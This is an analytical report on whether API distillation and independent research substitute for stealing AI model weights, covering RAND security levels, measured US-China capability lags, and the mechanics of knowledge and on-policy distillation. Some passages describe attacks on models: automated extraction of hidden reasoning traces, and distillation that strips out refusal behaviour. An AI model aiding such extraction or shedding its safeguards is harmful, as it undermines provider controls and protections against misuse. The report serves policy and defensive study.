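# Distillation and independent innovation as substitutes for stealing AI model weights

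## The claim and the terms it uses

The debate over whether Chinese AI developers need to steal American models to match them took its present form in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company that began inside the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which writes out step-by-step working before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 rivalled or beat leading American products on a range of benchmarks and had cost a fraction as much to build, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), and on 27 January technology companies with a stake in AI lost almost $1 trillion in market value. The obvious comparison was with o1, the reasoning model of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Two days later OpenAI announced that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according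 to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Distilling a model, in the broad sense now current, means training another model on its outputs. OpenAI sells its models' outputs, but its terms of use forbid customers to build competing models with them.

The public evidence was thin. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people possibly linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that outside developers pay to use its models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, told OpenAI. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" but gave no details. Much more specific accusations against several Chinese companies came a year later.

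Nobody in these accounts alleged that DeepSeek had broken into OpenAI's systems and copied a model. Some officials and newspapers obscured this, the most important feature of the episode, by using the word "theft" from the start. American developers had by then spent a good deal of money on preventing such break-ins, and security specialists were urging them to spend far more. If a follower could come close to o1 with purchased answers and its own engineering, then perhaps these defenses addressed the wrong threat, or one that no longer mattered much.

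### Weights, outputs and compute

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the finished list and enough chips can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the place where everything a developer has spent on data, computing and research comes together. Producing the weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of an earlier generation, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent for every thousand tokens (fragments of words) that a trained model processes. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs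 the architecture, the fixed structure of calculations that uses the weights, but RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

An API customer gets none of this. The customer sends a prompt, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the customer receives an answer. Some interfaces also return the probabilities that the model gave to particular tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. Many American developers hide the full reasoning trace, the working that precedes the answer. The model therefore remains a black box to someone distilling through an API. Sokhansanj (2026) emphasises this in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, arguing that "model theft" is the wrong name for the practice. The distiller learns how the model responds to the prompts it receives and has to train a different set of weights to behave similarly.

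*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the two phases of that training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, and so acquires broad knowledge of facts and patterns. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts difficult problems and receives a reward when it succeeds, so successful strategies become more frequent. A model with better pre-training gains more from post-training, and a model that has learned from good examples solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, which gives it more successes to learn from. Another company's outputs can be used at several points in this process, but they do not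 replace it, since a distiller still needs a reasonably capable model to start from.

All of it consumes compute, the calculation that a developer's chips can perform. Compute limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments its researchers can run beforehand, and how many copies of the finished model can serve users at once. American export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment have left China with what CNAS calls a large and growing deficit. Weight theft, distillation and independent research each relieve that deficit in a different way. A company that steals weights avoids the training run but still needs chips to run the model. Distillation moves some of the work of producing training data to the American provider's machines. Research into more efficient methods lets a company do more with the chips it already has, and the results carry over to its next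 model.

### What heavy security costs

RAND grades the protection of weights at five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defines each by the attacker it should defeat. The table gives each level's definition, the attacker's approximate resources, and one measure that RAND adds at that level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the resource estimates used here.

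| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through interfaces that resist copying |
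| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

"Heavy" weight security, whose value is in dispute, means SL4 and SL5. The lowest two levels consist largely of good practice that any careful technology company would follow. An intelligence service may hold a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so at SL4 RAND no longer counts ordinary software and general-purpose hardware as trustworthy at critical points. Developers have to build the essential protections into hardware, perhaps redesign their data centres, and run four independent layers of defence where SL3 requires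 two. These measures make researchers' work slower and less convenient. SL5 doubles the layers again, to eight, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and expects them to need government support. The benefit of this spending is also uncertain. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

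Much of the defence at the upper levels relies on the size of the file. Frontier weights occupy terabytes, and a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave through a connection limited to one megabyte per second. The answer to a customer's question occupies a few kilobytes and passes through at once, as it must if the developer is to sell answers. RAND includes distillation, which uses these answers, among the 38 attack vectors in its catalogue, and its SL3 remedies include a cap on queries from a single set of credentials. It also warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. However, the measures that make SL4 and SL5 expensive are overwhelmingly directed at people who want the file.

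### The substitution argument

The doubt that R1 raised about these measures can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. A model's outputs carry much of its capability to a student model that trains on them.
2. Independent research supplies most of the rest.
3. Together, outputs and independent research give followers about what stolen weights would give, and about as soon.
4. Security is worth only what theft would add beyond these alternatives.

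Therefore, heavy weight security buys little.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and both are matters of degree. They are hard to test separately because an observer who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell how much of its ability came from another model's answers. DeepSeek is an example of both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite its models as having reached competitive performance on several benchmarks with an order of magnitude less compute than American rivals, thanks at least in part to algorithmic innovations, which they say include distillation. Sokhansanj regards the contribution of distillation to the strongest Chinese models as unknown.

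Premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2. Even if a follower can get most of a model's capability from its outputs and all the rest from research, it may do so a year late, or it may reproduce the model's ordinary uses but miss an unusual ability that its prompts never elicited. A stolen file avoids both problems because it gives its holder, in the words of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research. The argument therefore depends mostly on the two uses of "about" in premise 3, and someone who fully accepts premises 1 and 2 can reject the conclusion by disputing either use.

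Premise 4 is a principle about value, and in its general form it is hard to resist. RAND accepts the limiting case: once a developer has released a model openly, guarding particular copies of it has no value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply similar reasoning to research ideas, where the likelihood that others will discover an idea for themselves is one of the factors in deciding how closely to guard it. A simple expression shows how the principle works. Let *T* be the harm that would follow if a given follower held the stolen weights, *A* the harm that the same follower can do with what it obtains by distillation and its own research, and Δ*p* the amount by which heavy security lowers the probability of theft. Then

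benefit of heavy security = Δ*p* × (*T* − *A*),

and a developer, or a government, should compare this benefit with the cost. If premise 3 is true, *T* − *A* is close to zero, and even perfect locks are worth almost nothing.

The expression also shows that the argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that *A* stays fixed. If providers found a way to stop large-scale distillation, *A* would fall, *T* − *A* would grow, and the same defences for weights would become more valuable. CNAS, like the substitution argument, starts from the fact that distillation bypasses those defences, but concludes that government and industry should work to detect and deter distillation. Premises 1 to 3 give no reason to choose between that response and spending less on defending weights. The second assumption is about who the follower is. A large Chinese developer has engineers, chips and capable models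 of its own, so its *A* may be high. A criminal group has few of these resources and could not train a comparable model, but it might well manage to run a stolen one on rented machines, so its *T* − *A* could be large even if premise 3 holds for every major Chinese company.

### Staying close, drawing level, overtaking

"China is closing the gap" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often used to support another. They differ in what happens to the lag, which is the time between the leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Followers stay close if the lag remains short but above zero, draw level if it shrinks to zero, and overtake if they begin to reach new levels of capability first.

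CNAS makes the most modest of these claims when it warns that distillation helps China to remain "an even faster follower". DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched, and on some tests beat, products on sale. OpenAI says that it follows "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models" (quoted in Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of stealing its AI model*). A follower that matches the products on sale may therefore still trail what OpenAI has in its own laboratory, and a distiller can query only the products on sale.

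The substitution argument requires only that distillation and independent innovation match what theft would give a follower, which is temporary parity with the leader. A thief who copies the leader's newest weights draws level that day but falls behind again when the leader finishes its next model, unless the thief can steal again or improve the stolen model without help. If a follower would have reached the same capability without theft some months later, the theft has gained it those months, and premise 3 is true only to the extent that they do not matter. This head start should be measured from when the weights can first be stolen, which can be well before the developer sells access to the model. The lag between public releases leaves out that earlier period, so it can understate the head start.

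## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Premise 3 of the substitution argument is that followers get what theft would give them "about as soon", so the first question is how far behind they are. By the autumn of 2026 several organisations had measured this lag, and most of their recent figures for Chinese or openly released models are between four and eight months. But their methods differ enough that two figures of "four months" can refer to quite different gaps.

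### From test scores to months

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Strong models soon solve nearly everything on an older benchmark, and few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, therefore fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks to give each AI model a single score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. The points have no meaning outside this scale, so whether eight points is a large gap depends on how long the leaders took to gain them.

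The lag is the gap measured in time. Models rarely have equal scores, so its length depends on how an analyst compares them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can match a Chinese model to the American model with the next lower score, match it to the one with the next higher score, or fit trend lines and compare those. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored about 139. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 137, and o1, released that December, scored 143. R1 therefore trailed by four months under the first method and one month under the second.

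With a trend line the conversion is simple:

lag in months ≈ 12 × (gap in points) / (points the leader gains per year).

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier, the best score any model has yet reached, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate, for the period since April 2024, was about 15 points a year.

### The gap since 2023

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, used the ECI to measure the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model over time. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and about 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, the paper gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, a score of 158. At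 14 to 15 points a year, that 5-point gap equals about four months.

SCSP estimated the values on its chart by eye and warns that they are approximate. The later ones agree well with Epoch AI's published scores, but the first, a gap of 26 points, depends heavily on when in September 2023 it is measured. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, released in the last days of that month, scores 112 on the index against 126 for GPT-4, so the gap roughly halved within the month. The formula also can't convert the 26 points into months, because it works only while the leader improves steadily, and GPT-4 was a sudden jump. The frontier rose only about half as fast before April 2024 as it did afterward. At that slower rate, 26 points would equal a lag of more than three years, although GPT-4 was then only six months old.

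Snapshots also depend on timing. The gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears, then grows with each American release until the next strong Chinese model, so a comparison made just after R1 or Kimi K3 shows it near its smallest. Epoch AI avoids this problem by measuring the lag on every day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. Every frontier model in those years was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four months to fourteen, the time Chinese developers took to surpass GPT-4.

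### Chinese models and open-weight models

Many of the available measurements compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, with closed models, which can be used only through the developer's interface or a partner's. This gives a similar picture to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published weights. In July 2023 Meta's open Llama 2-70B scored 113, which Qwen-14B only approached two months later.

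Companies also change their minds about whether to release models openly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Meta retreating from open release and the Chinese company Baidu abandoning closed models after R1's success. A decision like Baidu's can immediately narrow the gap between open and closed models without making any Chinese developer more capable.

Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. By the trend-line conversion, 8 points should be nearly seven months. The discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI matched models. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open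 model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K3's four-month lag comes from the trend line, so it is not comparable with the four-month average for open-weight models. In ECI points, the gap appears to have narrowed from 8 to 5, but it is hard to say whether the narrowing is real, because the first figure is a five-month average and the second compares a single pair of models.

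### Government tests

Governments have begun to run their own tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results, as its parent agency, NIST, notes. CAISI treats models like students sitting an examination. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

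*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the whole record of successes and failures, with equal weight for each subject area.

CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the fitted model is right, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that are hard enough for V4 Pro to solve only half.

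The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies models' cyber skills, which matter here because an attacker can use a capable model to do direct harm. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One set of tests has 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the other, a model must carry out an attack through a simulated network from beginning to end. Open-weight models did better on the separate tasks, but UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

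The results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, show how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of test. Both institutes tested the model, and CAISI published its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the independent analyst yaroslavvb (2026) also identified the first closed model to match its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmark scores.

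| Comparison | Closest American model | Its release | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | April 2026 (Opus 4.7) | Two months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 4 months |
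| All subject areas (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Simulated networks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The developer's estimate of the lag is the shortest, and the long simulated attack gives the longest. The two institutes' estimates for cyber skills are close, which is some reassurance about the impartiality of CAISI, an American agency with a mandate to assess the country's rivals.

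More recent measurements do not show the lag shrinking further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 16 October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind closed models on a version of the ECI for cyber skills. In September, open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

### Parity on benchmarks

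A developer can raise a model's benchmark scores without making it more capable in general, by training on similar problems or choosing methods that suit the test. The model then looks closer to the frontier than it is. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found that it trailed by about eight months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of those benchmarks were not public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

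GLM-5.2 also matched a leading American model on a public test but trailed it on an unpublished one. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

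Tuning is a plausible explanation, and Epoch AI offers it for the tendency of open-weight models to do worse on private benchmarks, but it may not be the only one. Most leading models score above 90% on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics tests, so these tests could not show a large difference even if one existed. PortBench also requires a long piece of work, while GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions with four options. And V4 Pro did badly on one public benchmark of hacking challenges, where CAISI estimated its score at 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. Some of what looks like tuning is therefore probably a real weakness at long or difficult practical tasks. The distinction matters little for the substitution argument, because under either explanation equal scores on popular benchmarks do not establish equal ability.

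Kimi K3 is the clearest case that suggests a model can trail by only four months on a composite score and still lack a capability altogether. It was only 5 ECI points behind Claude Fable 5, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it comfortably beat GLM-5.2. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the strongest American models. These were preliminary tests on a small set of tasks.

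Some testing choices have the opposite effect. UK AISI did little to get the best performance from open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. These effects seem small compared with the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag.

### Models that nobody outside can test

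All these lags are measured from one public release to another. Epoch AI's second reason for thinking its figure may be too low is that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. A Chinese developer may also hold back a finished model, so correcting the lag means adding the time the American developer waits and subtracting the time the Chinese one waits. If the American developer waits four months and the Chinese one waits one, a measured lag of five months is really eight. No outside organisation knows these waiting times well enough to make the correction.

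### A steady lag

The gap in SCSP's series fell sharply until January 2025, then tripled before the end of the year. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months and 7 points for open-weight models between January 2023 and October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. UK AISI's cyber figures did fall, but it cautions that they do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump that two American models made in April 2026. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI itself thinks the lag has been roughly constant, mainly because the compute gap has not changed much.

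The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. When the frontier rose by about 8 points a year, a developer seven months behind trailed by fewer than 5 points. At the present rate, the same lag amounts to more than 8 points. On these measurements, Chinese developers have stayed close but have not caught up.

Chinese models have nonetheless improved a great deal in absolute terms. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A buyer who needs one of those tasks done may hardly care that a better model exists. The lag matters more to defenders, because it is the time they have to repair software before attackers get the same tools.

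## How one model learns from another's outputs

Distillation may be one reason why Chinese developers trail by months rather than years. How much it can explain depends on what a student model can learn from a teacher. The teacher's owner can pass on much more than an API customer can buy. People who say that Chinese companies distil American models mean distillation in the broad sense used so far. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, distinguishes this from the technical sense, knowledge distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution.

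### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score *z*, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. The conversion is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens get a larger share.

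Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used this formula to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one. They started from the observation that the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. A network that classifies pictures may give a photograph of a BMW a very small probability of showing a garbage truck, but it gives an even smaller one to a carrot. The label "BMW" contains nothing about which objects resemble each other. The student therefore trains on the teacher's whole distribution, with both models at the same high temperature so that the small probabilities count. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

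*L*(distillation) = *T*² × Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*),

where *p* is the teacher's softened distribution and *q* the student's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, but this differs from the divergence only by a quantity that the student cannot affect. The factor *T*² offsets the weaker training signal at high temperatures, which matters when a developer also trains the student on the correct labels.

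"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network (the student) made 146 errors when trained normally and 74 when it also learned to match a large network (the teacher), which made 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. During training, its only information about 3s had been the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

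For a language model, the developer sums the same loss over every position in a text. This requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, which ordinary API responses do not include.

### Learning from sampled text

An API customer receives the tokens that the teacher happened to draw. The usual way to learn from them is supervised fine-tuning, with the loss

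*L*(fine-tuning) = −Σ*ₜ* log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₍<*ₜ*₎),

where *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *y*₍<*ₜ*₎ stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the student gives a higher probability to what the teacher wrote.

As a toy example, suppose a model solving a quadratic equation has written "First, we". For the next token, the teacher gives "factor" a probability of 0.70, "complete" (as in completing the square) 0.25, and "guess" 0.05. The student starts with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. At a temperature of 1, each training step moves a token's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The targets are the teacher's probabilities if the student learns from the full distribution, but 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others if it learns from a single sample.

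| Next token | Teacher | Student | Change from full distribution | Change if the sample is "factor" | Change if the sample is "complete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| complete | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| guess | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

From the full distribution, the student learns in one step that "factor" is the best choice, "complete" is a reasonable alternative, and "guess" is poor. Its loss reaches zero when its probabilities exactly match the teacher's. Raising the temperature to 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, giving the less likely tokens more weight.

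Training on a single sample of "factor" lowers the student's probabilities for "complete" and "guess" equally, although the teacher gives "complete" five times the probability of "guess". If the student trained on this one example until the loss reached zero, it would give "factor" a probability of 100%. One time in four, the sample will be "complete", and training on it will lower the student's probability for "factor", the teacher's most probable word.

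These errors cancel out over many samples. The average change for "factor" is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.25 × (−0.40) + 0.05 × (−0.40) = 0.30, the same as from the full distribution. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* describes fine-tuning on a teacher's text as a Monte Carlo approximation, one based on random samples, to learning from the teacher's distribution. The customer gets the same information as the owner but with much more noise, and needs more data to average it out. Even after twenty samples, there is a 36% chance that "guess" has never appeared. Real training data rarely repeat a context exactly, so the student usually gets one sample per context and has to average across similar contexts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the number of outputs a distiller can obtain and the compute available to train on them among the factors that determine the student's abilities.

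### What a teacher can supply

CNAS lists four uses of a teacher model: writing synthetic data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data and grading answers. They differ in what the student model receives.

A developer can ask the teacher to write exercises, solutions, dialogues or software tasks, then train the student to predict that text in pre-training or imitate it in supervised fine-tuning. Lambert says that synthetic text has largely replaced human writing as the source of example answers for fine-tuning. The distiller chooses the prompts and need not collect examples of the teacher refusing requests. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) notes that distilled models often fail to inherit safe behaviour, such as resisting attempts to bypass their restrictions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) adds that a student may learn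 skills useful for cyberattacks from a teacher's harmless answers about coding and defence.

Reasoning traces are also text that the student imitates, but they teach it much more than answers alone. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which reveals little about how to solve the next problem, while a trace gives the student a target at every step. Traces are also much longer. By Lambert's figures, Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 set of instructions and answers, has about 200 tokens per prompt, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of reasoning examples, has more than 8,000. Traces can be used in pre-training, but Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters most in supervised fine-tuning and in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. There it can start a model off in a field where it is weak,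 but a long process of generating and filtering more data, and then of reinforcement learning, has to follow.

A teacher model can help clean data that the developer already has. It marks duplicates, errors and junk, such as worthless pages in pre-training data or fine-tuning examples with subtle mistakes in their reasoning. The developer deletes these and trains the student on the rest. The student doesn't have to train on any text the teacher wrote, so it probably won't pick up the teacher's style, and this kind of help should be hard to detect in the finished model.

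A teacher that grades answers provides a score or a preference between two answers, which a developer can use in reinforcement learning. CNAS points out that checking a simple sum does not require a capable grader, but judging whether a model has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language does. Sources disagree about how much a teacher's grading matters. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a Congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting traces to pipelines that also include data cleaning and preference training. Lambert accepts that some have tried American models as graders but doubts that it helps them much, because grading during reinforcement learning is messy and the strongest models cost too much to use for it at scale.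 Both accounts could be true, since a developer may well use a method that helps only a little.

Lambert also observes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind the leading open reasoning datasets have struggled to replace their existing teachers with stronger models, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. A follower without access to the newest American model may therefore lose less than expected.

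### Why the student has to make its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the student's weights in proportion to

*r* × ∇ log *q*(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the student's own attempt, *r* is the reward it earned, and ∇ log *q* is the direction in which the weights must move to make that attempt more likely. If the developer replaced *y* with a teacher's solution and set *r* to 1, the expression would be exactly the step that supervised fine-tuning takes. A teacher therefore cannot make the attempts on the student's behalf, because training on the teacher's attempts is simply imitation.

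The examples a student imitates don't teach it to recover from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a beginner seldom reaches. A student trained only by imitation may write a token the teacher would never write, then have to continue from a point that none of its examples covered. Suppose it slips on one token in 10,000 and, once off course, gets every later token wrong. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, it would make about 48 errors on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered from each slip immediately. According to Lambert, research on imitation in robotics and games shows that errors can grow with the square of the task's length under pure imitation, but only in proportion to the length if an expert also corrects the learner's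 own attempts. He cautions that for language models this is more of an analogy than a theorem. Still, it suggests that imitation should work worst for long tasks. The tests described above found Chinese models weakest on such tasks, but they cannot show that imitation was the cause.

The student model has to make its own attempts at the problems, which also limits how much computing a distiller can shift to its supplier. An American model can write the problems and grade the solutions, but the attempts have to run on chips that the student's developer owns or rents.

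Reinforcement learning makes poor use of these attempts, because a long solution may earn only one verdict, right or wrong, with no indication of where it went wrong. On-policy distillation gives the student more feedback. The student writes the attempt, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher then scores each token. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab uses, the reward for a token is

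*rₜ* = log *p*(*yₜ*) − log *q*(*yₜ*),

where the teacher's probability *p* and the student's probability *q* both depend on everything the student has written so far. In the toy example, a student that wrote "factor" would receive +0.56, "complete" would earn −0.18, and "guess" −1.79.

In imitation, the student learns what the teacher would do in situations the teacher reached, whereas on-policy distillation trains the student in situations it has reached itself, including those that follow a mistake. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed a general form of the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, which can mix the student's attempts with fixed examples. They assumed that the student could already write passable answers, because a teacher's feedback on incoherent text is of little use. The method can also require less computation than reinforcement learning.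 Thinking Machines Lab cites a report from Alibaba's Qwen team in which on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the chip time and produced a better score on a mathematics test.

An ordinary API customer cannot do this with an American model. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, but the customer receives only the teacher's own text. The teacher and student must also divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies often don't. The customer can still ask the teacher to grade a whole attempt, but this gives one judgement, while the owner of the weights could get thousands of probabilities.

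Developers therefore mostly use on-policy distillation within their own model families. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate expert models and distilled them into V4 Pro, according to Lambert. Other developers use a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a hint in its prompt, and the student learns to work without it. A Chinese technical report that mentions distillation may therefore describe work that involved no American model.

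### What providers can withhold or spoil

A provider can make its outputs less useful to distillers, but distillers and honest customers buy the same product, so most defences affect both.

The most common defence is to hide the model's reasoning trace, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. Customers get a summary at most, so they can't check how the model reached its answer. Providers may also withhold token probabilities, which some customers use to judge how confident a model is. The model still produces the hidden trace, and an attacker may be able to extract it. OpenAI tested this with automated attacks on its own models. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning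 in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports. Because these were internal tests, they don't show how OpenAI's defences fare against attackers it did not anticipate.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces, even perfectly, may hinder distillers less than the traces' value suggests. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that in OpenAI's study of cyber skills, a student model trained on exact traces kept its advantage after further training only at the largest amount of compute tested. Distillers can also learn from open-weight models, whose traces nobody can hide.

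A provider can go further and reserve a model for customers it has chosen, or leave certain capabilities out of the public version. This is the most complete protection if the chosen customers are trustworthy. It is also the most expensive, because the provider loses the business of everyone it shuts out, and it does not protect against theft of the weights.

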